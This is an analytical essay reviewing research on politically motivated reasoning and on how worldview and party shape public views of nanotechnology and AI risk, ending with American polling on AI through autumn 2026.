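*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) questions whether experiments like Kahan's show political motivation. These experiments keep a study's methods the same and switch its conclusion at random. But for most partisans, switching the conclusion changes both whether they want it to be true and whether they already believe it.

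A Republican who works out that a gun ban cut crime may recheck his arithmetic because the answer is bad for his side, or because he has thought for years that bans don't work and an unexpected answer is more likely to be a mistake. A careful accountant also rechecks a surprising total, though she will miss errors if she never checks the unsurprising ones. The experiment therefore violates the excludability assumption, which requires that random assignment affect the outcome only through the cause under study. Tappin and colleagues make the same objection to experiments that attribute a statement to a friendly or a hostile source, because people may have honest reasons for trusting one source more.

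They call for designs that better isolate the motive. The most obvious approach is to ask people what they believe beforehand and see whether politics still matters after adjusting for those beliefs. When Stagnaro and colleagues did this, the advantage of a politically welcome answer shrank only from 9.3 points to 8.1, and agreement with prior beliefs added a separate 6.1 points. Politics and prior beliefs both seem to matter, but one survey question measures a prior belief imperfectly, so some of the apparent effect of politics may be due to prior beliefs that the question didn't capture.

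Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, ran four studies with 4,010 participants, comparing how people judged politically relevant research when they knew its results with how others judged it without knowing them. According to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), participants first said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it, then rated the quality of an invented study. Both participants' beliefs and their preferences contributed to the bias.

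*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) describes an experiment designed so that people's prior beliefs should not affect how they judge new information. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions with numerical answers about gun laws, immigration, climate change and other topics. For each question, they gave the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below their number. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and participants had to judge which.

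Suppose a Democrat's middle guess is that a gun law cut homicides by 10%, so she thinks the true reduction is equally likely to be larger or smaller. She then receives a message that it was larger. The truthful source would send this message if the reduction was larger, and the lying source would send it if the reduction was smaller. Since she considers these equally likely, the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should learn nothing about which source sent it. Her prior belief about gun laws doesn't justify any other answer, because her guess already accounts for it.

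Participants thought messages that favored their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that went against it. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics. A preregistered replication on a new sample a year later produced the same main findings. Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them. Thaler checked whether people had misreported their middle guesses or misunderstood the two sources, and neither problem seems to explain the results.

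This is strong evidence that wanting something to be true affects judgment, but it doesn't show why people want it. A Democrat may want gun laws to work because her friends do, because she has campaigned for them, or because she wants an easy way to save lives. Only the first is clearly identity protection. Solution aversion would produce the same pattern among Republicans who dislike gun laws for their own reasons.

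Defenders of the theory can also argue that prior beliefs can themselves reflect group loyalty. If everyone a man respects believes that gun bans fail, and he believes it for that reason, then relying on that belief is an indirect form of group loyalty. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that motives and prior beliefs are hard to measure separately, since people may report as a belief what they would like to be true, or want something to be true because they sincerely believe it. They think that bias most likely comes from both. Kahan's group has proposed studying unfamiliar issues, where people have no settled belief to rely on but may still sense which side a finding helps.

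However, in an unplanned analysis, Yu and Opfer replaced political outlook with what each participant had believed beforehand about gun control or the skin cream. Numeracy then helped more when the table agreed with that belief, for the skin cream as well as for guns. Since nobody's identity depends on a skin cream, this suggests that attachment to one's own opinion could produce motivated numeracy without politics. But on the skin cream, people were right 61% of the time when the table contradicted their belief and only 37% when it agreed, which neither theory would predict.

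### Do people move toward unwelcome evidence?

Misreading a table is one way to resist evidence. The backfire effect, a more alarming claim that became popular in the 2010s, is that correcting people makes them hold their mistaken beliefs more firmly. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 participants on 52 issues chosen because backfire seemed likely, and no correction produced it. Guess and Coppock, in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and did not find it either.

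Coppock's later book, *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), argues that people on opposite sides usually change their views in the same direction and by similar amounts when given the same information. They still disagree afterwards, as fair-minded people with different priors do. Williams (2023) defends the theory of partisan bias in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* but acknowledges the evidence that partisans revise even strongly held beliefs.

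These findings can be reconciled with the gap in the table experiments, because in most persuasion experiments the researchers state the finding in plain words, whereas Kahan's participants had to work it out from raw numbers. A person who misreads a table as supporting his side may then update his beliefs correctly on what he thinks he saw. Hutmacher and colleagues note that motivated reasoning seems most common when information is ambiguous. The messages in Thaler's experiment were as ambiguous as possible, and afterwards people moved their estimates away from the average more often than toward it.

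People can also resist evidence by updating in the right direction but too little. Ann, the imaginary reader of uplift trials, went from 20% to 95% after four of them because she counted each in full. If she had distrusted unwelcome results and given each a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, she would have ended at 56%. A test for backfire would not detect this, yet she would be almost undecided about a claim she should consider nearly certain. Coppock's finding that both sides move by similar amounts suggests that people rarely discount short, clear messages this heavily, but readers of a technical report have many more chances to do so.

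Some people accept a corrected fact without changing their related opinions. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, corrected a claim about rising crime that Donald Trump had made in 2016. His supporters' beliefs about crime became more accurate, but their opinion of him did not change. Their continued support was not resistance to the evidence about crime, since voters can like a candidate for many reasons. Similarly, a libertarian can accept a high estimate of uplift and still oppose licensing.

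A trial of misuse uplift produces a table much like the one in the gun problem, with novices who did or didn't have an AI system in the rows and success or failure in the columns. Suppose that 12 of 60 novices with AI complete a task, compared with 5 of 40 without it. Going by the raw counts, AI seems to more than double success. The rates, 20% against 12.5%, suggest a smaller effect, and with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. A statist could reasonably cite the higher rate as a warning, and a libertarian could reasonably call the result inconclusive.

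## Nanotechnology and AI: what worldviews predict about unfamiliar technologies

Most Americans had opinions about guns long before a psychologist showed them a table, so it is hard to separate what they wanted the table to show from what they expected it to show. Asking about a technology that few people have heard of removes part of this difficulty. In a national survey in December 2006, 53% of Americans said they had heard nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules, and 28% said they had heard just a little.

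Most people who knew something about nanotechnology liked it. Some commentators concluded that everyone else would come to like it too as they learned about it, an idea researchers called the familiarity hypothesis. Kahan's group suspected that the public would instead divide by worldview, and ran an experiment to test both predictions. They published it in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) gives a fuller account of the experiment.

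### Balanced information, divided readers

The sample was 1,862 adults from a national panel. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The remaining 350 or so also read one paragraph on its benefits and one on its risks, in random order. The benefits included stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and better ways to treat disease. The risks were that some nanomaterials might harm people who breathe them in and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy. Everyone then said whether the benefits would outweigh the risks or the other way round, and whether greatly or slightly. Answers were scored from 1 to 4, with higher scores more favorable to nanotechnology.

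A polling firm had earlier asked the same people for their opinion before and after reading. Kahan and colleagues compared separate groups instead, because people who answer twice may change their second answer just to seem open-minded.

| Average score | Definition only | Definition and balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
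| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | -0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | -0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | -0.01 |

The information did not change the average view of nanotechnology, but it moved the groups apart. Without it, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favorable to nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists, and with it they were 0.24 points less favorable.

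Individualism seems to account for most of this difference. Both communitarian groups scored lower by the same amount, whether or not they favored hierarchy, and both individualist groups scored higher. The difference between individualists and communitarians was significant at the 5% level, while the difference between hierarchists and egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level. Both tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only differences in the predicted direction, which makes them easier to pass.

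A shift of 0.16 points on a four-point scale is small, but the figures in the published article make the effect look much larger. Kahan reports that, without the information, 61% of hierarchical individualists and 61% of egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. With it, 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians thought so. These percentages are predictions from a statistical model that holds earlier familiarity constant, not counts of answers. The informed group also had only about 350 people, which gave the model little data on each worldview, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

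Psychologists usually explain this kind of division by prior beliefs. For example, people who already disagree about the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and end up further apart. Kahan points out that most of his participants had no prior beliefs about nanotechnology, so a more general attitude to risk must have guided how they read the evidence. This improves on the gun experiment because hardly any participants can have been following a party cue, as few had heard a politician mention the subject.

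People who have never heard of nanotechnology still have opinions about industry. Suppose one person thinks that four in five new industrial products turn out to be safe, and another thinks that two in five do. A short definition of nanotechnology tells them little about what kind of thing it is. A longer text that mentions sunscreen, food containers and sporting goods lets each of them apply their general belief about industrial products to nanotechnology. They will then disagree, even though neither has misread the text or treated the benefits and risks unfairly. A statistician could describe what Kahan calls a predisposition as a prior about a broader category.

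The result is also hard to explain as identity protection in particular. Kahan attributes the predisposition to people's wish to agree with their group, but in 2006 nobody's friends had a position on nanotechnology, so nobody could lose standing by picking the wrong side. The participants may have guessed which answer their group would favor, but their general views of business or regulation explain their answers just as well.

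A follow-up experiment suggests that people's opinions depend heavily on who makes the argument. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, attributed the arguments about nanotechnology to advocates whose values participants could guess. When the advocates took the side people wouldn't expect, participants formed opinions opposite to those that usually accompany their worldviews. When the advocates' values had no consistent connection to the side they took, the cultural division disappeared. The predisposition was therefore weak enough for a trusted messenger to reverse it. Americans have not since fought over nanotechnology as they fight over guns or the climate.

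### Why the people who knew about nanotechnology liked it

Kahan and colleagues also found the correlation that the familiarity hypothesis was based on. In the group that read only the definition, 81% of the people who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of those who knew little or nothing.

However, the people who knew about nanotechnology also gave lower risk ratings to almost everything else, including nuclear power, mad cow disease, genetically modified food, private gun ownership, the internet, pornography and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology can't have made them less worried about mad cow disease. Something else must have made them both unworried and curious, and it could also explain their approval of nanotechnology.

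A one-unit rise on the individualism scale raised the odds of knowing more about nanotechnology by 39%. Sex, race and education also mattered. Kahan and colleagues estimated that a Black American who was average in every other respect had a 10% chance of being familiar with the subject, while a white man with a doctorate and strongly individualist views had a 63% chance. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan says that people who like technology and think it can be safe tend to hear about new technologies before everyone else.

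The experiment tests more directly whether knowing about nanotechnology makes people approve of it, because it gave information to people who hadn't sought it out. Among participants who had known little or nothing, the average score was 2.51 both with and without the balanced paragraphs. This result doesn't support the idea that knowledge leads to approval, though two short paragraphs teach people little, and a semester's course might do more.

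Anyone who chooses to study AI has probably liked technology for years, so a gap in opinion between AI specialists and the public can't show how expertise affects a person's beliefs. People nonetheless often attribute the specialists' optimism to their knowledge.

### The closest study of AI

The closest AI equivalent of Kahan's work is a survey by O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* It covered 3,524 American adults in May 2021 and, at about the same time, 425 students finishing a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech, most of whom already worked in computing.

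Respondents said whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, and whether it should be used, "carefully managed" and "regulated by the government." They answered first for AI in general and then for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, predicting crime and autonomous weapons. The survey also measured four values: individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and skepticism about technology. It used short versions of Kahan's scales for the first two.

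O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyzed the public's answers with a structural equation model, a set of regression equations that a computer fits all at once. The model can be drawn as boxes joined by arrows. Some boxes stand for traits that no single question captures, such as individualism, which the model estimates from what a person's answers to four related questions have in common. The arrows show what the researchers assume influences what. They run from demographic traits and values to perceived benefit, and from all of these to support for using, managing and regulating AI. The computer finds the arrow strengths that best reproduce how the answers vary together in the survey.

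To see how much values matter, the researchers removed every path from the four values to the five opinions about AI, refitted the model and compared how much the two versions explained.

| Share of variation explained | With values | Without values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| AI should be used | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 23.5% | 9.0% |
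| Government should regulate AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Values seem to influence support for using AI largely by influencing whether people expect to gain from it. Removing values from the model made it much worse at explaining support for government regulation but hardly changed how well it explained support for use. This is because the smaller model still included perceived benefit, which strongly predicts support for use. Without values, however, the model explained only about half as much of the variation in perceived benefit.

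The figures for support for use are also the least reliable in the table, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues advise caution about them. In another comparison, they removed the arrows from perceived benefit instead, and the explained share of support for use rose from 47% to 77%. Removing a useful predictor shouldn't improve a prediction, so this share evidently depends a lot on how the researchers draw the diagram.

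The 11.7 percentage points that values add for regulation are an upper limit on what Kahan's two scales would add to the same model, and the scales' contribution could be much smaller. The comparison removes all four values together, and one of them, attitudes toward technology, is very close to an opinion about AI. Its items include "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" and "I am worried about where all this technology is leading."

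The model also can't show whether values shape opinions of AI or the reverse. The researchers assumed that values come first, and they acknowledge that a different diagram could fit the same answers equally well. The assumption was reasonable in 2021, because few people cared enough about AI for it to change their politics. It becomes less safe as political arguments about AI become common.

### Individualists, conservatives and egalitarians

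As Kahan's theory would suggest, the more individualist respondents were, the more benefit they expected from AI and the more willing they were to see it used. Individualists had also been more inclined to see the benefits of nanotechnology.

Conservative respondents, like older ones, expected less benefit from AI and were warier of its use, but they were also less willing to have the government regulate it. Solution aversion alone would not produce this pattern. If people doubted the dangers of AI because they disliked regulation, the opponents of regulation should have been most at ease with AI.

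Conservative and older respondents had reservations about AI, but they were more supportive than others of using it in crime prediction and autonomous weapons. Kahan's scales leave out police and military powers, so predicting who would trust a state with advanced AI probably requires asking about those powers directly.

Surprisingly, egalitarians in this survey expected more benefit from AI and supported its use more than other people did, even in autonomous weapons. Egalitarians are usually more suspicious of new technologies, and the nanotechnology experiment gave weak evidence of the same pattern. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may see automated decisions as a way around unfair human hierarchies, though they note that this view conflicts with the growing evidence of bias in such systems. Among the students, egalitarians were less favorable to AI weapons, perhaps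 because they had heard more of the campaign against such weapons.

Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts in front of them. Kahan's full scales guard against this by mixing items that point in opposite directions, so that a person who agrees with everything scores in the middle. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found in pilot surveys that the mixed version gave unreliable results, and kept only items where agreement means more of the trait. Habitual agreers would then score high on egalitarianism, individualism and support for AI. They would also score high on risk aversion, which likewise predicted more support for AI, contrary to the usual pattern.

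When the researchers dropped the least attentive respondents, the results changed little. This is evidence against simple carelessness as the explanation, though attentive people can also tend to agree with survey items. Skepticism about technology predicted less support for AI, so people were responding to the items' content. The reversal may be real, but building a theory of egalitarians and AI on it would be rash until someone replicates it with balanced questions.

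### What the students' answers can and cannot show

On a five-point scale, the students were 1.17 points more supportive of using AI than the public and 0.82 points more confident that it would benefit society. The two groups' views on government regulation were almost identical (a difference of 0.02 points), and the students were rather more in favor of careful management.

As with nanotechnology, knowledge is only one possible reason for the students' enthusiasm. The students were younger, richer, more liberal and much more likely to be male than the public. They were also less individualist, more egalitarian and less skeptical of technology. The group was too small for O'Shaughnessy and colleagues to run their full model, so they couldn't estimate how much of the gap would remain between otherwise similar people.

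The researchers looked for signs of self-interest. If people in the industry persuade themselves that their work is good for the world, the students should rate every profitable use of AI more highly than the public does. The students did rate self-driving cars (by 1.29 points) and job automation (by 0.76) more highly, but they were slightly less likely than the public to think that AI recommendation systems, a very profitable use, were good for society. The researchers take this as a sign that background and values matter more than professional interest. This result only weakly supports that conclusion, because it is a single counterexample and few of the students worked on recommendation systems or even directly in AI.

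People gave all these answers 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The survey defined AI through examples such as blocking spam and identifying people in photographs, and none of its questions concerned a chatbot that might help someone plan an attack. It measured what people wanted and roughly how they felt at a single point in time, and it included no experiment.

### How much does political outlook explain?

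Other surveys mostly measured conservatism or left-right position instead of worldview, and they found smaller effects. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, first surveyed 400 Americans from an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants read a short introduction to AI, including warnings that it might take jobs or harm people, then rated how risky it would be to rely on AI and how comfortable they would feel doing so.

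Socially conservative participants were less comfortable with AI, but conservatism alone explained only 1% to 4% of the differences in comfort between people. The link was strongest for self-driving cars and weakest for medical diagnosis. Women were about 10 points less comfortable than men on a 100-point scale. In later studies, Castelo and Ward dropped the warnings and saw the same pattern, but only for tasks where a mistake would be serious.

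Conservatives' greater wariness of AI runs against what Kahan's work on the environment would suggest, since hierarchical and conservative people tend to play down the dangers of industry. Castelo and Ward rely on a different theory, that conservatives are more sensitive to threats in general and so are wary of AI because it is new and its consequences are uncertain. The two theories differ on which side should be more afraid of a new technology, and the nanotechnology and AI results don't settle the question. Conservatives became slightly more favorable to nanotechnology after reading about it, but were warier of AI.

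Castelo and Ward also argue that perceived risk explains the link between conservatism and discomfort with AI. When they controlled for perceived risk, the direct link nearly disappeared for both cars and diagnosis. But "how risky is it to rely on AI?" and "how comfortable would you be relying on AI?" are nearly the same question, and a survey that asks both at once can't show that the first answer causes the second.

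*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany, conducted in June 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. It used a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of boxes and arrows like a structural equation model, except that the computer works out most of the arrows from the data. The computer repeated its search on 2,000 resampled versions of the survey to settle on a diagram. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's AI rules were adequate, and also on how they intended to vote.

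The first of those results is less informative than it looks, because someone who finds the rules too weak has already said that he wants rules. The second looks more like evidence for a political effect, but the researchers ruled out in advance any effect of opinions about AI on political preference, so they could not have found that worry about AI changes how people vote. They also sorted voters only into left, right and other, which would scatter libertarians and statists across all three groups.

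The largest of these surveys, by Lundgren and Tallberg, covered seven countries and found no significant link between ideology and support for regulating AI. In their full regression, people on the left supported regulation 0.09 points more on a seven-point scale than people in the political center, and people on the right 0.04 points less. People who saw AI as a risk to society supported regulation 0.63 points more than those who saw it as an opportunity, nearly five times the gap between left and right.

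The next table puts these results on one scale. The two rows for Lundgren and Tallberg are rough conversions of the point gaps and assume that the groups compared are the same size.

| Predictor | Opinion | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Four values (O'Shaughnessy and colleagues) | Government should regulate AI | About 12% |
| Four values (O'Shaughnessy and colleagues) | AI will benefit society | About 15% |
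| Social conservatism (Castelo and Ward) | Comfort with relying on AI | 1% to 4% |
| Left or right (Lundgren and Tallberg) | AI requires regulation | About 0.2% |
| High or low perceived risk (Lundgren and Tallberg) | AI requires regulation | About 4% |

For comparison, worldview explained 29% of the variation in concern about climate change in Kahan's 2012 survey and about 6% for nuclear power. The higher AI figures in the table include the questions about technology, so worldview's share could be closer to the nuclear power figure than to the climate one. None of the surveys suggests that people in the US or elsewhere had split over AI as they have over climate change.

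Lundgren and Tallberg's results don't show that outlook is unimportant, though. Kahan's theory holds that outlook affects policy opinions by first affecting how people see the risk. A regression that includes both counts any influence outlook has through perceived risk as part of the effect of perceived risk. Suppose that people on the right were 20 percentage points more likely than people on the left to see AI as a risk rather than an opportunity. Going by the regression, this would raise their average support for regulation by about 0.13 points, the amount by which it otherwise falls short of the left's, so the two effects would cancel. The American survey of 2021 found a similar combination, with conservatives more wary of AI but less supportive of regulating it.

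Lundgren and Tallberg's measure of ideology makes their result harder to reconcile with the theory. Their index averages three questions, on income equality, public or private ownership, and how much responsibility the government should take. These questions overlap with Kahan's individualism scale far more than a label such as "conservative" does. However, the survey pooled respondents from Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, so a link in one country could easily disappear in the average.

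Trust in the national government did not predict whether people wanted AI regulated, but it did predict whom they wanted in charge. Respondents with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for government authorities over technology firms. Those with more confidence in technology companies had a weaker preference for government, but on average still slightly preferred it. Trust may therefore better predict which remedy people choose than how dangerous they think AI is.

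### Measuring beliefs about misuse

The German survey came closest to asking about misuse. It asked whether AI would spread more misinformation, and it counted potential misuse among the fears that people described in their own words. Neither gives an estimate of uplift, meaning how much harm AI lets someone do. The broader question of whether AI is a risk or an opportunity, which Lundgren and Tallberg also asked, is even less informative about uplift, which is a narrower and more factual matter. A person could answer "opportunity" and still believe that a chatbot makes a novice far more dangerous, or answer "risk" while thinking only of unemployment.

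In the surveys, individualists were more favorable than other people to both nanotechnology and AI, so libertarians may well give lower estimates of uplift. The surveys don't support a guess about egalitarians, because the results for the two technologies point in opposite directions. Conservatives seem likely to be wary of AI without wanting the usual remedy, which would place them on neither side of the usual argument about control.

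Kahan's design would suit the question better than another opinion poll. A researcher could give one group only a definition of misuse uplift and another a short, balanced account of what AI does and does not add to a textbook and a search engine, then ask both how much more likely a novice is to succeed with AI. A third group could see named advocates on each side, and a fourth could see the same advocates with their positions switched. This would show how much people's answers depend on who makes each argument.

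Such an experiment works best before people have made up their minds, and many may not have done so about AI. Only 23% of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents could answer three easy questions about AI, such as picking out Anthropic as an AI company. Those who could were more in favor of regulating AI than the rest. In 2006, by contrast, the Americans who knew about nanotechnology were the least worried about it.

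## AI risk in American party politics, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 surveys, American conservatives were somewhat warier of AI than liberals, but liberals are now the warier group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, it was 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026.

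Few people's worldviews change much in three years, so worldview alone can't explain the reversal. Either AI has come to mean something different to each side, or the two sides listen to leaders who now say different things. If beliefs about AI risk are becoming a sign of group membership anywhere, as Kahan's theory requires, the obvious place to look is the American parties.

### Early laws that both parties supported

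Between 2019 and 2022, state legislatures considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked why party conflict was so rare at first. They emailed all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, got 129 replies from 44 states, and then traced four laws through hearings and votes.

The legislators largely agreed about the danger. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that they would be easy to address. About two-thirds wanted to start regulating at once, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed much more about the remedy, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to think the risks outweighed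 the benefits for police use of AI (51% to 18%) and autonomous weapons (65% to 29%). Only about 43 Democrats replied, so the small gaps mean little, but gaps of 30 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers name four things that can trigger a party split. One is how a bill's supporters define the problem. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican proposed rules for software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. When supporters argued that the software could be racially biased, opponents denied that the bias existed. The sponsor dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias, asked only that the public be able to inspect it, and won a unanimous vote.

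The choice of policy tool can also trigger partisan division. Illinois legislators from both parties voted in 2019 to make employers notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of their applicants and hires. A bloc of Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement provisions.

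Who testifies on a bill also matters to whether the vote splits by party. When Colorado debated insurers' use of AI in 2021, ten insurance associations opposed twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. No academic testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed the limits, and some Republicans voted in favor.

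The last trigger is the existing policy area a bill falls into. Colorado's facial recognition law covered schools as well as the police, which kept it out of the usual argument about crime.

Four cases can't establish how often any of this happens, and Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, which excludes any that failed because of partisan conflict. They also suspect that some of the agreement was shallow, since Republicans may have accepted light rules to prevent stricter ones, and Democrats may have accepted them as a first step.

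On this account, misuse uplift should be less partisan at first. Neither party is as closely associated with fear of terrorism as Democrats are with racial justice, so people in both could easily accept that the problem exists. But the main remedies, such as licensing and limits on open-weight models, are formal measures of the kind that divided the legislators. The parties will most likely agree that the danger exists but disagree about what to do. Solution aversion could then lead them to disagree about the danger as well.

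### Two vaccines, one of them partisan

Kahan's favorite example of a factual question that became partisan by accident involves two vaccines, which he discussed in the journal *Science* in 2013. Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex, and health authorities recommend vaccinating children against both. Federal officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991, and states added it to their school requirements with little controversy. Most parents heard about it from a pediatrician, and coverage passed 90%.

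The first HPV vaccine went on sale in 2006, for girls and women only. Its manufacturer, Merck, lobbied state legislatures to make it compulsory for schoolgirls. Many parents therefore first heard of it in the political news, as a fight between social conservatives and their opponents. Kahan concludes that people divided over the vaccine because of how they learned about it, and that the science had little to do with the division.

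The comparison is persuasive but uncontrolled. Unlike a baby's hepatitis B shot, an HPV shot for an 11-year-old girl makes parents think about sex, so the HPV vaccine might have been controversial even if doctors had introduced it quietly. Still, states required the hepatitis B vaccine too, which is evidence that making a remedy compulsory doesn't necessarily polarize people.

AI's introduction to the public has been closer to that of the HPV vaccine. The companies that make AI also issue many of the warnings about it and ask for regulation. Most people hear these warnings in the news and have no equivalent of a pediatrician to give them a second opinion.

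### What voters said in autumn 2026

The party gap in worry about AI seems recent. Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found in October 2025 that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. The Pew Research Center likewise reported in November 2025 that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life, though they differed on regulation.

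By the following autumn, pollsters were finding clear gaps between the parties. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, in an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 adults on September 24-28. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, in a poll on September 18-21.

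Despite these gaps, Democrats and Republicans agree on a good deal. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15-16, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties thought keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation should each be a high priority for the government. The parties differed on whether it should prioritize the environment and competition with other countries.

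The table converts some of the gaps into the share of variation in answers that party explains, which is the measure used for the earlier surveys. The conversion is rough because it leaves out independents and assumes the two groups are the same size.

| Survey, 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | About 6% |
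| AP-NORC (Labow), September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | About 5% |
| YouGov, September | Worried that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | About 3% |
| *Trump and AI*, September | Safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | Under 1% |

Party predicts views of AI risk about as well as worldview predicted fear of nuclear power in Kahan's 2012 survey, and far less well than worldview predicted fear of climate change. A finer answer scale might show a stronger link, since a yes-or-no question discards information. But a majority of Republicans and a large majority of Democrats agree that AI is moving too fast, and the parties don't agree like that on issues where they have fully sorted.

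Part of the partisan gap may reflect concern about technology in general. In another YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology of any kind might end the human race.

Fear of misuse in particular looks common in both parties. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll also found that 86% wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Even if all the opponents were Republicans, they would make up only about a third of the party.

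ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 750 Republican voters on May 8-10 how concerned they were that adversaries, terrorists or criminals could use advanced AI to cause serious harm to Americans. ARI, an advocacy group that favors regulation, reports that 83% were very or somewhat concerned. Even if every Democrat were concerned, the gap between the parties would be 17 points. Neither these polls nor the earlier surveys asked about uplift.

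### Disagreement about facts and about priorities

Most of the poll questions mix factual judgments with value judgments. The clearest case is whether AI is moving "too fast", which nobody can answer without deciding what would be lost by slowing down.

Two voters can agree on every fact about AI and still answer a poll differently. Both may think that slowing AI would make a disaster less likely but a Chinese lead more likely. The one who minds a Chinese lead less is more likely to tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast.

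Republicans seem to value the race with China more than Democrats do. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of June 22-28, 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. This 20-point gap is nearly as large as the 22-point gap over the pace of development and could explain a good part of it.

In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April preferred stricter AI rules, even if the United States might lose its lead in AI as a result.

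Priorities explain less of YouGov's finding on whether the risks are very serious, because that question is about the risks themselves. But it doesn't specify which risks, and a Democrat may be thinking of jobs, discrimination and data centers' electricity use. Axios (2026) reports that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans in a May 2026 Harris Poll expected AI to harm their careers and wages. Two people who think an AI-assisted attack is equally likely could therefore still give YouGov different answers.

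Democrats may also be making a reasonable judgment about who is in charge. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 86% of them disapproved of the president's handling of AI policy. A danger is greater when the people responsible for containing it are bad at their jobs, so people who distrust the administration should rate the risk higher. If this explains much of the gap, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president. But it would also reverse if voters were simply copying their leaders. A reversal would therefore rule out a stable effect of worldview, but it would not show whether voters were judging the administration or following their party.

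### What party leaders have told their voters

President Trump has been consistently enthusiastic about AI. On September 13, 2026, speaking in Ireland, he dismissed new safety warnings as the work of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen." Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, notes that it was unclear whom Trump meant, since the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division were by then calling for a slowdown.

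Some of Trump's allies see warnings about AI risk as a ploy by the biggest AI companies to lock in favorable regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said that companies that think AI is moving too fast can slow themselves down. The accusation of a ploy gives people a reason to distrust the companies, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

Democratic leaders saw the matter as just as urgent but were much less clear about what to do. Basu reports that Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority, and that House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called his members together to discuss it. Proposals ranged from a committee of inquiry to a ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders supported.

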